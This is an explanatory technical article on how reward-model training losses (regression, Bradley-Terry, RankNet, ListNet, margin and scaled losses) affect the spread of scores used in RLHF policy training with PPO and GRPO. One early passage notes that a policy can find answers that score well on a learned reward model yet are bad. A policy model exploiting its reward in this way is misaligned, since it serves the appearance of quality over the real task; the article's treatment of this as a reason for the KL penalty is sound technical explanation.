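# Ranking losses, regression and binary preferences for training reward models: score compression and stable policy optimisation

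## What a reward model is and how its training loss can use graded labels

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward, that represents how good the answer is. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into this number. Nobody has a formula for how good an answer is, so the reward model learns to score answers from examples that people or other language models have judged. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, the policy, learns to write answers that get higher rewards.

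The judgements can be ratings, choices between two answers, or orderings of several, and developers can build a training loss (the quantity that training minimises) from any of these. The choice of loss affects how widely the scores are spread. Two reward models may put the same answers in the same order while one spreads its scores over most of the range from 0 to 1 and the other squeezes them into a few hundredths. The policy trains on the scores, not the order, so the squeezed scores may be too weak a signal. *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which policies trained stably on rewards from ranking losses but failed to converge on rewards from regression.

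### From judgements to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a family of models based on GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, which gave the policy its starting point. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked four to nine answers, and the reward model learned to give higher scores to higher-ranked answers. Such judgements are noisy, and any two contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

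In the second stage the reward model takes the place of the judges. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, puts the length of this loop at thousands or even millions of batches. Over that many updates the policy can find answers that score well and are nonetheless bad, because the reward model only approximates the judges. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

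$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of that answer under the current policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is its probability under a frozen copy of the starting policy. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily drift from the starting policy is penalised relative to the reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used a penalty of this kind. The penalty is no longer universal, and Lambert's *Lecture 10* lists several 2026 recipes for tool-using agents that drop it. He connects its shrinking role to rewards from programs that check the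 answer, which are much harder to over-optimise than a learned reward model.

How strongly one answer moves the policy depends on its advantage, meaning how much better its reward is than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the answer more probable and a negative one makes it less probable, and a larger advantage makes for a larger push. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, takes its baseline from an additional network, the value function $V$, which learns to predict the reward the policy will earn. In the simplest form the advantage is just $r - V$. PPO also clips its updates, so that an answer's probability has no incentive to move further than a set fraction in one round. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which came out of the AI company DeepSeek's work on mathematics, has no value function. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to one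 prompt, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Because of the division, narrowing the scores by shrinking every reward to a tenth of its size leaves the advantages in GRPO unchanged. In PPO's simplest form, the advantages also shrink to a tenth once the value function has adjusted to the new rewards.

### Five explanations and their labels

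Bailleux and colleagues work with short explanations of why one sentence does or does not follow from another. One of their examples is small enough to carry through by hand. The premise is "A man is playing guitar on stage", the hypothesis is "A musician is performing", and there are five candidate explanations of why the premise implies the hypothesis:

- 0.92: cites both sentences and names the evidence, that playing guitar on stage is a form of musical performance.
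- 0.71: gives the same reason in one plain line.
- 0.58: asserts that the premise supports the hypothesis and stops there.
- 0.32: calls the pair a contradiction, because one sentence mentions a man and the other a musician.
- 0.14: nonsense about penguin migration and umbrellas.

The numbers are quality labels from 0 to 1. They come from a scoring rule that includes a random draw, not from human readers, so the second decimal means little.

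### Kinds of label and kinds of loss

These labels are numeric ratings. They give an ordering of the explanations from best to worst, which in turn gives the outcome of all ten possible choices between two explanations. Neither the ordering nor the choices include the sizes of the quality gaps. A choice between the explanations at 0.92 and 0.71 records only a winner and a loser, as does a choice between those at 0.92 and 0.14, though the gaps are 0.21 and 0.78. Repeated choices can recover some information about gap sizes, since judges who split over a close pair and agree over a distant one reveal which gap is wider.

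Developers often discard the magnitudes. The InstructGPT contractors also rated outputs from 1 to 7, but the reward model's loss uses only the comparisons. According to Lambert, the most common practice with graded ratings is to reduce them to a chosen and a rejected answer. Meta's Llama 2 was an exception because its loss included a margin that grew with the difference between the ratings, so a 5 against a 2 required a wider score gap than a 5 against a 4. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements from it.

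A pointwise loss depends on one answer at a time. The usual choice is regression by mean squared error (MSE), with $s_i$ for the predicted score and $y_i$ for the label:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (s_i - y_i)^2$$

This loss reaches zero only when every score equals its label, so a perfect fit would reproduce the gaps between labels as well as their order. In practice, fits are imperfect, and the errors tend to pull scores towards the average.

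A pairwise loss depends on two answers to the same prompt. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry loss, where $s_w$ is the score of the preferred answer and $s_l$ that of the rejected one:

$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma(s_w - s_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a judge prefers the first answer. The probability is 50% for a difference of 0, about 73% for 1 and about 95% for 3. It depends only on the difference, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. This allowed Ouyang and colleagues to shift their scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. They also split each ranking into all of its pairs, which gives six pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. They kept the pairs from each prompt in the same batch, because a reward model trained on shuffled pairs overfitted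 within a single pass over the data.

A listwise loss depends on the scores of the whole set at once. In ListNet, the one that matters most for the claim by Bailleux and colleagues, a softmax converts the labels into shares $P_y(i)$ that sum to 1 (each share is proportional to $e^{y_i}$) and the scores into shares $P_s(i)$ in the same way. The loss is then the mismatch between the two sets of shares:

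$$L_{\text{ListNet}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_y(i)\,\log P_s(i)$$

ListNet therefore uses the sizes of the labels. Other listwise losses, such as the one based on the Plackett-Luce model of rankings, use only their order.

The pairwise and listwise losses in this family were developed in web search, where the field is called learning to rank. The prompt is a search query, the candidates are pages, and the labels grade each page's relevance. *PiRank* (Swezey, Grover and colleagues, 2020) explains that the field needed special losses because the measures search engineers want to improve depend on each item's place in the sorted list. Places do not change smoothly with the model's parameters, so gradient-based training cannot optimise these measures directly. A search engine uses its scores only for sorting, but in RLHF the score itself goes into the policy update. Good results in search therefore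 don't show whether the gaps between a ranking loss's scores are suitable for training a policy.

### Measuring order and measuring spread

Spearman correlation compares two orderings by computing the ordinary correlation coefficient on ranks instead of values. It runs from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (exact reversal). For the five explanations, a model that swaps only the best two gets 0.9, the same as a model that swaps only the worst two.

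Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) treats those two mistakes differently, because it gives most weight to the top places. Swezey and colleagues define it in two steps. First comes the discounted cumulative gain,

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{2^{y_{(j)}} - 1}{\log_2(1+j)}$$

where $y_{(j)}$ is the true label of the answer that the model puts in place $j$. NDCG is this sum divided by the sum for the correct order, so a perfect ordering gets 1. The numerators for the five explanations are about 0.89, 0.64, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.10, and the divisors for places one to five are 1, 1.58, 2, 2.32 and 2.58. In the correct order the terms add up to 1.69. Swapping the best two lowers the sum to 1.59 and the NDCG to 0.94. Swapping the worst two barely registers, at 0.996.

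With short lists and labels between 0 and 1, an NDCG of 0.8 is not evidence that a reward model works. Ranking these five explanations in exactly the reverse order still gives an NDCG of 0.67, and random orderings average 0.83.

Neither measure changes if the scores move closer together but keep the same order. To measure spread, Bailleux and colleagues use the separation ratio, which is the standard deviation of the predicted scores divided by the standard deviation of the labels. A ratio near 1 means that the scores vary about as much as the labels, and a ratio near 0 means score compression. The ratio suits scores that are on the same scale as the labels. Bradley-Terry scores are on a different scale from 0-to-1 ratings because the differences between them are log-odds of winning a comparison, so dividing their spread by the spread of the ratings mixes two units.

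### The right order with the wrong gaps

Bailleux and colleagues report the scores that two reward models, one trained with regression and the other with ListNet, assigned to the five explanations. The lower rows of the table are calculated from those scores.

| Explanation | Label | Regression score | ListNet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the evidence | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Short reason | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
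| Bare assertion | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Wrong relation | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Nonsense | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Standard deviation | 0.277 | 0.012 | 0.276 |
| Separation ratio | | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Spearman correlation | | 0.97 | 1 |

The regression scores are in the right order, apart from a tie at the top that may only be due to rounding to two decimals, but their spread is too narrow. Order and spread are independent. Reversing the ListNet column would leave its separation ratio at 1.00 but change its Spearman correlation to −1. Multiplying the regression column by 24 would raise its separation ratio to about 1 without adding any information.

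How wide a gap must be for a policy to learn from it depends partly on the KL penalty. Lambert shows in his lecture that the policy that maximises reward minus this penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Bailleux and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 in their PPO runs. At that value, the regression scores multiply the odds of the best explanation against the nonsense by $e^{0.3}$, or 1.35, while the ListNet scores multiply them by $e^{7.8}$, roughly 2,400. But a developer could get the same factor of 2,400 from the regression scores by lowering $\beta$ to about 0.004, so the effect of a gap's width depends on the developer's choice of $\beta$.

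The true gaps between scores also compete with error, and rescaling may not help with that. The error comes from the reward model, PPO's value function and the finite size of each batch. If a loss shrinks the true gaps and the reward model's mistakes in the same proportion, a larger multiplier or a smaller $\beta$ fully corrects for it. But if it shrinks only the true gaps, any multiplier that restores them enlarges the mistakes too. We can't tell from a low separation ratio which has happened, since true gaps and mistakes both contribute to the standard deviation of the scores. GRPO rescales in this way when it divides by the standard deviation. Its advantages place the best and worst explanations 2.6 standard deviations apart with the regression scores and 2.8 with the ListNet scores, so the two hardly differ, provided the scores are otherwise sound.

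Some evidence suggests that the scale of a reward model's scores does little harm by itself, even in PPO. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that reward models trained under different settings had very different output ranges, and that its PPO experiments were quite robust to this variation. The paper mentions this among its implementation details and did not test it in a controlled way. A model's output range also combines the spread between answers to the same prompt with the spread between prompts. Only the first can help a policy learn which answer to prefer, because a good baseline subtracts the second. Normalising the scores does not separate the two. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* rescaled its rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 across prompts and answers from the starting model, but a reward model could meet that condition while giving every answer to the same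 prompt the same score.

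## Pointwise regression and why its scores shrink

Regression treats each label as a target for the score to hit. When judges disagree about an answer, no single score can hit every target, and the score with the lowest squared error is the average of the labels. To derive this, let $\mu(x)$ be the average label that judges would give to a prompt and answer $x$. The expected loss of any score $s$ then splits into two parts:

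$$\mathbb{E}\left[(s-y)^2 \mid x\right] = (s-\mu(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)$$

The cross term from expanding the square averages to zero because deviations from an average cancel out. The second part, the judges' disagreement, is the same for every $s$, so the loss is lowest at $s=\mu(x)$. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, obtain the same split for a loss that compares ratings with predicted ranks instead of scores. They point out that individual ratings may often contradict the true order, but the fitted order is still right as long as better answers get better ratings on average.

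### Why a well-fitted model has narrower scores than its labels

Suppose half of all answers have a true quality of 0.4 and half 0.6, and each rating is 0.1 too high or too low with equal probability. The labels are then 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, while a perfectly fitted regression model gives scores of 0.4 and 0.6. The scores have a variance of 0.01 and the labels 0.02. The separation ratio compares standard deviations, so it is $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71.

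The law of total variance gives the general rule:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathrm{Var}(\mu(x)) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)\right]$$

A well-fitted model's scores equal $\mu(x)$, so the first term is the variance of its scores. The second is the part of the label variance that no function of $x$ can predict. Since the leftover $y-\mu(x)$ is uncorrelated with $\mu(x)$, the covariance between scores and labels is simply the variance of the scores. The correlation is therefore

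$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\mu,y)}{\sigma_\mu\,\sigma_y} = \frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\sigma_\mu\,\sigma_y} = \frac{\sigma_\mu}{\sigma_y}$$

and the last expression is the separation ratio. If half the label variance is predictable, both are 0.71, and if a quarter is, both are 0.5. A ratio of 0.1 is the correct result only when the model can predict no more than 1% of the label variance.

### Noisy labels and missing information

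The scores in this example are spread more narrowly than the labels because noise has widened the labels. The scores keep the true gap of 0.2, so they aren't compressed relative to quality. Changing the loss would not remove the noise. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) splits a reward model's test error into bias, variance and label noise, and the noise term is the same for all the training regimes it considers.

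Now suppose raters make no errors. An explanation starts at 0.3 and gains 0.2 for citing the premise and another 0.2 for getting the logical relation right, and the four combinations are equally common. The labels are again 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. A model that can detect only the citation will give 0.4 without one and 0.6 with one, the average labels of the two groups. Its correlation and separation ratio are both 0.71, as before. But the best and worst explanations now differ by 0.4 in quality and only 0.2 in score, so this is real compression. *CARMO* (2024) works out the extreme case for a linear reward predictor whose only input is a feature unrelated to quality. The least-squares solution then gives every answer the average label.

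*Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) describes the same effect in models that estimate household wealth from satellite images. If an image looks like an 80 on the wealth index, but the training data contain one example at 80 and thousands near 70, the model's prediction moves towards 70. Such predictions tend to vary less than their targets even under ideal conditions.

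Developers can separate noise from missing information by collecting more ratings. Averaging four independent ratings per answer cuts the noise variance to a quarter. This raises the ratio from 0.71 to 0.89 in the example with noisy raters but leaves it at 0.71 in the example with the undetected feature. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) uses a statistic that serves the same purpose for automated graders of schoolwork, the proportional reduction in mean squared error. It estimates the share of the variance in students' true scores that the machine's scores explain, after allowing for human rating error. It would be 1 for the model with noisy raters and 0.5 for the model that misses a feature.

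A model that misses a feature needs a better base model, more varied training data or more input, such as a reference answer. Stretching its scores afterwards is a poor substitute. Pettersson and colleagues fit a line that predicts the model's outputs from the true values, then invert it to correct the outputs. In the citation example the line has a slope of 0.5, so the correction turns 0.4 and 0.6 into 0.3 and 0.7. This makes the average score right at each level of true quality, which suits their purpose of comparing groups, but it doubles the squared error for individual answers from 0.01 to 0.02.

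Rater noise can also cause real compression if the errors pull ratings towards the middle of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, a rater who clicks at random one time in five gives answers that deserve a 5 an average of 4.6, and answers that deserve a 1 an average of 1.4. Regression on these ratings learns a gap of 3.2 instead of the true 4. Multiplying the scores by a constant restores the gaps if raters are equally careless on all answers.

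### Underfitting

A reward model can also give narrow scores because it underfits, even when it has the information it needs. If its scores start out nearly constant, too few training steps, a low learning rate or a strong penalty on large parameters can keep them close together. In the example with noisy raters, an underfitted model might score the two kinds of answer 0.49 and 0.51. The correlation is still 0.71, since rescaling does not affect it, but the separation ratio is only 0.07.

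The calibration slope, which comes from regressing the labels on the scores, detects this. It equals the correlation divided by the separation ratio, so it is 1 for a well-fitted model and 10 for the underfitted one. *Think before you shrink* (2023), a paper on prediction methods that deliberately pull estimates inward, distinguishes the calibration slope from the slope of the reverse regression, of predictions on true values. Pettersson and colleagues use the reverse slope, with labels as the true values. When the labels are partly unpredictable, that slope is below 1 even for a well-fitted model, so a reverse slope of 0.5 is not a sign of underfitting.

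The natural remedy is more training or a weaker penalty. Multiplying the scores' distances from their mean by the calibration slope also works if the model has shrunk all gaps equally, and it restores 0.4 and 0.6 exactly in the example, but the shrinkage may be uneven. Shamir and Warmuth (2025), in *Selective Matching Losses*, note that squared error is equally sensitive over the whole range of scores. If most labels lie in the middle, a model of limited capacity can lower its loss mainly by fitting the middle, leaving the rare excellent and terrible answers poorly separated. Ratledge and colleagues (2022), whose method Pettersson and colleagues test, add a penalty on whichever fifth of the label range has the largest average error.

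### Raters who use part of the scale

If a judge gives almost everything a 7 or an 8 out of 10, a well-fitted model will do the same. The separation ratio doesn't detect this problem because it divides by the spread of the labels. A histogram of each judge's labels shows it.

*PHUDGE* (2024) reports a case without this problem. A language model was trained to grade answers from 1 to 5 on data constructed so that the grades were evenly distributed, and MSE gave a higher correlation and lower error than the classification losses tested. The paper attributes this result to the even distribution and describes regression as unstable and hard to optimise when labels are biased.

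When judges use different parts of the scale, developers can subtract each judge's mean and divide by that judge's standard deviation, provided the judges rated comparable sets of answers. Otherwise the adjustment erases real differences in quality. It also can't separate answers of different quality that a judge gave the same score. Those answers need new judgements, perhaps with a clearer description of each grade or a side-by-side comparison. Kharyal and colleagues had raters judge clips of simulated robots on an open-ended scale, so a rater who had already used the lowest grade could give a worse clip a lower one.

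Even a sound reward model will give bunched scores if the policy's answers have become alike.

### Does squared error compress scores?

Write $r$ for the separation ratio, and $\bar s$ and $\bar y$ for the mean score and mean label. For any set of scores, well fitted or not,

$$\frac{L_{\text{MSE}}}{\sigma_y^2} = (1-\rho^2) + (r-\rho)^2 + \frac{(\bar s-\bar y)^2}{\sigma_y^2}$$

Hydrologists use a similar decomposition to find out why a model of river flow fits badly. *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric* (2026) credits Gupta and colleagues (2009) with separating squared error into errors of mean, variability and correlation. In the formula above, the middle term is zero when the separation ratio equals the correlation and grows as the ratio moves above or below it. Minimising squared error therefore narrows the scores only until the ratio equals the correlation.

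This contradicts the usual explanation of why "MSE compresses scores". Bailleux and colleagues state that minimising MSE produces conservative estimates, and give an example in which labels of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 become scores from 0.52 down to 0.48. Even if we rescale the labels to run from 0 to 1, those scores have a loss of 0.115, compared with 0.125 for giving every answer 0.5 and zero for a perfect fit. A model that ends training with such scores has hardly minimised the loss.

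Noise in their labels can't account for the compression either. Their labelling rule draws each label at random from a range that depends on the quality tier, for example 0.70 to 1.00 for the best explanations and 0.00 to 0.30 for nonsense. Ignoring the rule's small adjustments for wording and length, a model that recognised only the tier would have a separation ratio of about 0.93. Their regression model had a ratio of 0.089 and a Spearman correlation of 0.51. If its Pearson correlation was also near 0.5, stretching its scores nearly sixfold around the mean label would have cut its squared error by about a fifth. The compression is therefore much more likely to come from poor fitting than from the loss's optimum.

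The statement could still be true in practice. If regression underfits at settings that work for other losses, developers who reuse those settings will get a narrow range of scores. That would be a reason to tune the learning rate or rescale the labels before giving up on regression.

### Gap sizes and a common level

Regression uses the absolute level of the ratings as well as the sizes of the gaps between them. Kharyal and colleagues note that comparisons lack both. One of two bad answers still wins its comparison, even if both would be rated poorly. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences within a prompt, so it leaves each prompt's level undetermined. Regression fixes the level by tying scores to labels, so a 0.4 on one prompt means the same as a 0.4 on another, to the extent that raters applied the same standard to both. Developers can then discard every answer below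 a threshold, or find the prompts on which the policy does badly.

The drawback is that regression has to fit the exact ratings, not just their order. Zhu and Klabjan (2020) observe in *Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings* that a model can order items correctly without matching their exact ratings. Differences between prompts can also dominate the fit. If 60% of the label variance lies between prompts, a model that learns only which prompts tend to get good answers has a correlation and a separation ratio of 0.77, yet gives all answers to the same prompt the same score. Developers should therefore compute both measures within each prompt.

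### Labelling single answers as good or bad

A cruder pointwise method asks judges only whether an answer is good ($y=1$) or bad ($y=0$). The usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{BCE}} = -y\log\sigma(s) - (1-y)\log(1-\sigma(s))$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(s)$ equals the probability that a judge calls the answer good. A score of 0 therefore means that half the judges would approve, whatever the prompt, while a Bradley-Terry score of 0 has no such meaning on its own. Bailleux and colleagues label their Bradley-Terry model "binary classification", so the names of the two methods are easy to confuse.

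How much good-or-bad labels reveal about the size of the gaps between answers depends on how much judges disagree. With a cut-off at 0.5, the guitar explanations with labels 0.92, 0.71 and 0.58 are all good. If every judge agrees, the labels don't distinguish the best explanation from the bare assertion, and the loss keeps falling as all three scores rise without limit. If 95% of judges approve of the best explanation and 60% approve of the bare assertion, the loss is lowest when their scores are 2.9 and 0.4.

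Using more grades does not necessarily solve this. White and colleagues (2024) developed a classification loss for several ordered grades. Kharyal and colleagues show that this loss pulls the scores within a grade towards the midpoint of that grade's interval, even if the true rewards differ.

Good-or-bad labels can also supplement comparisons. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trained reward models on simulated preferences and added labels that recorded whether a single answer cleared each of two quality thresholds. The models predicted a mean and a standard deviation for each answer's quality, and they recovered both more accurately with the extra labels than with preferences alone. The results improved as more answers were labelled.

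## Pairwise losses: Bradley-Terry, RankNet and LambdaRank

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952 as a way to turn the results of paired comparisons into ratings. Each contestant $i$ has a strength $u_i>0$ and beats contestant $j$ with probability $u_i/(u_i+u_j)$, so a contestant three times as strong as its opponent wins 75% of the time. For a reward model, the contestants are answers to a prompt and the score is the logarithm of the strength, $s_i=\log u_i$. The probability then depends only on the difference between the scores:

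$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}=\sigma(s_i-s_j)$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the judges' choices as probable as possible. Maximising a product of probabilities is the same as minimising the sum of their negative logarithms, so each choice adds $-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)$ to the loss.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain what this assumes about judges. Each answer has a fixed true quality, each judge adds a personal error to it, and the judge picks whichever answer then looks better. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the difference between the two errors has a logistic distribution. They also point out that a reward model's training set typically has only one comparison per answer, whereas one public leaderboard rated 130 language models from more than 1.7 million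 comparisons, over 26,000 per model. One comparison is too few to estimate an answer's strength, so the network has to infer each score from features that the answer shares with others.

The gradient of the loss is simple:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_w}=-\sigma(s_l-s_w),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_l}=\sigma(s_l-s_w)$$

Each comparison pushes the preferred answer's score up and the other answer's score down by the same amount, which equals the probability the model assigned to the wrong outcome. This amount is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.27 when the preferred answer leads by 1, 0.05 when it leads by 3, and 0.95 when it trails by 3.

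### One loss, different sets of pairs

Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, introduced RankNet, a neural network for ordering search results. They start from a target probability $\bar P_{ij}$ that page $i$ belongs above page $j$, and use the cross-entropy between target and prediction:

$$C_{ij}=-\bar P_{ij}\log\sigma(s_i-s_j)-(1-\bar P_{ij})\log\sigma(s_j-s_i)$$

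With a hard label, $\bar P_{ij}=1$, the second term vanishes and the first is the Bradley-Terry loss. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) multiplies the score difference by a constant, but this only changes the units of the scores. *The LambdaLoss Framework for Ranking Metric Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2018) derives RankNet's loss by treating relevance grades as a set of Bradley-Terry comparisons. So if a reward model labelled "RankNet" does better than one labelled "Bradley-Terry", the cause must be something other than the formula, such as the choice of pairs, soft labels or the training settings.

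The methods usually differ in which pairs they train on. RankNet uses every pair of pages that answer the same query and have different grades. A developer with the five guitar explanations could likewise use all ten pairs, or just one, which would give no direct information about the other three explanations.

With all ten pairs, the pushes on each answer add up. If the five scores start out equal, the best explanation gets a push of 0.5 from each of its four wins, for a total of 2, and the others get 1, 0, −1 and −2. These first pushes are evenly spaced, although the labels are 0.21, 0.13, 0.26 and 0.18 apart, because hard-label RankNet uses only the order of the labels. As training continues, the gaps between scores also depend on how easily the network can tell the answers apart. Nonsense about penguins is easy to recognise, so its score may fall far below that of the explanation with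 the wrong relation, even though their labels are close.

The ten pairs from a ranking of five explanations are not independent judgements. Burges, Shaked and colleagues prove that the probabilities for neighbouring pairs determine all the others, because log-odds add up. If each explanation beats the next with a probability of 73%, the log-odds are 1 for each neighbouring pair and 4 for the best against the worst, so the best beats the worst 98% of the time.

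InstructGPT's reward model was a RankNet in this sense, since Ouyang and colleagues trained it on all the pairs from each ranking. Keeping a ranking's pairs together also saves computation. With nine answers, processing each of the 36 pairs separately would mean running the model on 72 answers instead of nine. Burges, Ragno and Le described a similar shortcut for RankNet in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (2006). They summed the gradients from all the pairs in a query's results before updating the network, which made training 5 to 8 times faster on web data.

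### What sets the width of the gaps

Suppose a fraction $p$ of judges prefer answer A to answer B, and let $d$ be A's lead in score. The expected loss is lowest where the pushes from the two groups of judges cancel:

$$p\,\sigma(-d)=(1-p)\,\sigma(d)\quad\Rightarrow\quad d=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The score gap between responses A and B that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss is 1.1 if 75% of judges prefer A and 2.9 if 95% do. Label errors narrow this gap, as disagreement does.

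If every judge prefers A, no gap minimises the loss. It is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.05 at 3 and 0.00005 at 10, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. Burges, Shaked and colleagues noticed this limit, pointing out that no set of underlying strengths can reproduce a ranking in which A always beats B, B always beats C and A always beats C. Reward-model data often have the same effect in training, because each pair has one recorded result and a large enough network can fit nearly all of them.

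In that case the width of the gap depends on when training stops. If the two scores were free parameters that started out equal, gradient descent with small steps would give

$$d+e^{d}=2t+1$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. The gap reaches 3 at $t\approx 11$ and 6 at $t\approx 204$. Once the gap is wide, doubling the length of training adds only about 0.7. In a real network all the scores share parameters, so the curve will differ, but there is still no width at which the loss would hold the gap in place.

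Regularisation can limit the score gap $s_w-s_l$. With a penalty of $c\,(s_w^2+s_l^2)$ added, the gap that minimises the loss is 2.1 for $c=0.05$ and 3.9 for $c=0.005$. A penalty on the network's parameters has a similar but less direct effect.

The rule for choosing a checkpoint also affects the spread of a reward model's scores. Burges, Shaked and colleagues kept the network with the fewest wrongly ordered pairs on validation data, and Burges, Ragno and Le kept the one with the highest NDCG. Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so two checkpoints that rank responses identically will tie even if the gaps between their scores are very different.

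Choosing a reward model by its Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs does constrain the spread of its scores. If a model orders 75% of held-out pairs correctly and gives every pair the same score gap, its held-out loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the gap is 1.1. With a gap of 3, the loss is 0.80, worse than the 0.69 from giving all answers the same score. A developer can also correct the spread after training by dividing all the scores by the constant that minimises the held-out loss.

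Soft labels also give finite gaps. If three of four judges prefer A, RankNet can train with $\bar P=0.75$ and a target gap of 1.1. A tie becomes $\bar P=0.5$, which equal scores fit best. When Burges, Shaked and colleagues added ties to artificial data, the share of test pairs in the right order barely changed (68.8% with ties and 69.0% without, for the largest training set), but that share doesn't measure how ties affect the spread of scores.

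### Each prompt's level is free

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences within a prompt, so it doesn't fix the prompt's average score. Burges, Ragno and Le compare the pages returned for a query to masses and the gradients on their scores to forces. The forces within a query should sum to zero, or the average score would accelerate up or down. In a neural network the average can still drift, because an update made for one prompt changes the scores for others. A prompt's average score is then a by-product of the shared parameters and their starting values.

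GRPO removes each prompt's reward level exactly by subtracting the mean reward of each group of answers. The level also doesn't affect which policy maximises reward minus the KL penalty, because a constant added to the reward of every answer to a prompt cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. But PPO's value function has to learn each prompt's level, and its errors go into the advantages. It has more to learn when levels vary widely and arbitrarily.

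Comparing answers to different prompts would put their scores on a common scale. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt, because their theory treats a prompt and its answer as one item with one score. But judges may find comparisons across prompts hard to interpret, since it isn't obvious whether a passable answer to a hard question is better than a good answer to an easy one.

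### Using the strength of a preference

Annotators can also record how much better the winner is. For Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators compare each pair of answers and rate the winner as slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3). The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair. They then dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. The plain loss could have learned the size of the gap between two answers from how much annotators disagreed. Filtering removes much of that disagreement, so training depends more on the recorded strength $m$ to learn the gap.

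There are two ways to put it into the loss. The margin version, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues credit to Meta's Llama 2 team, subtracts the strength from the score difference:

$$L_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l-m)$$

Their own scaled version multiplies the loss by it:

$$L_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)$$

The table compares these losses for a strength of 3. The last column is for the case where three in four judges prefer one answer, the rest prefer the other, and all of them call their preferred answer "much better".

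| Loss | Push at a gap of 0 | Push at a gap of 3 | Best gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| Margin | 0.95 | 0.50 | 3.7 |
| Scaled | 1.50 | 0.14 | 1.1 |

The margin loss widens the optimal score gap, while the scaled loss only makes the model learn the pair faster, as if the pair occurred three times in the data. Neither limits the gap when judges are unanimous. If scores were unconstrained and training ran for a long time, the gap for a "much better" pair would end up about 2 wider than for a "slightly better" pair under the margin loss, and about 1.1 wider under the scaled loss.

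The units of $m$ matter for the margin because score differences are log-odds. A margin of 3 multiplies the odds that the model must reach by 20, while a margin of 0.78, the difference between the best and worst guitar explanations, multiplies them by only 2.2. In the scaled loss, multiplying every strength by the same constant has the same effect as changing the learning rate (and weakening any penalty).

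Scaling has a drawback when opposing judges differ in how strong their preferences are. If 75% of judges find A slightly better and 25% find B much better, the two sides have equal weight, and the loss is lowest when A and B get the same score. The score difference is then no longer the log-odds that a judge prefers A. Averaging the judgements for each pair beforehand, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, keeps opposing votes on the same pair out of the loss.

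The recorded strengths had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the answers' separate helpfulness ratings. But where two answers had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. A strength calculated from the ratings would be zero for those pairs, so the scaled loss would ignore them.

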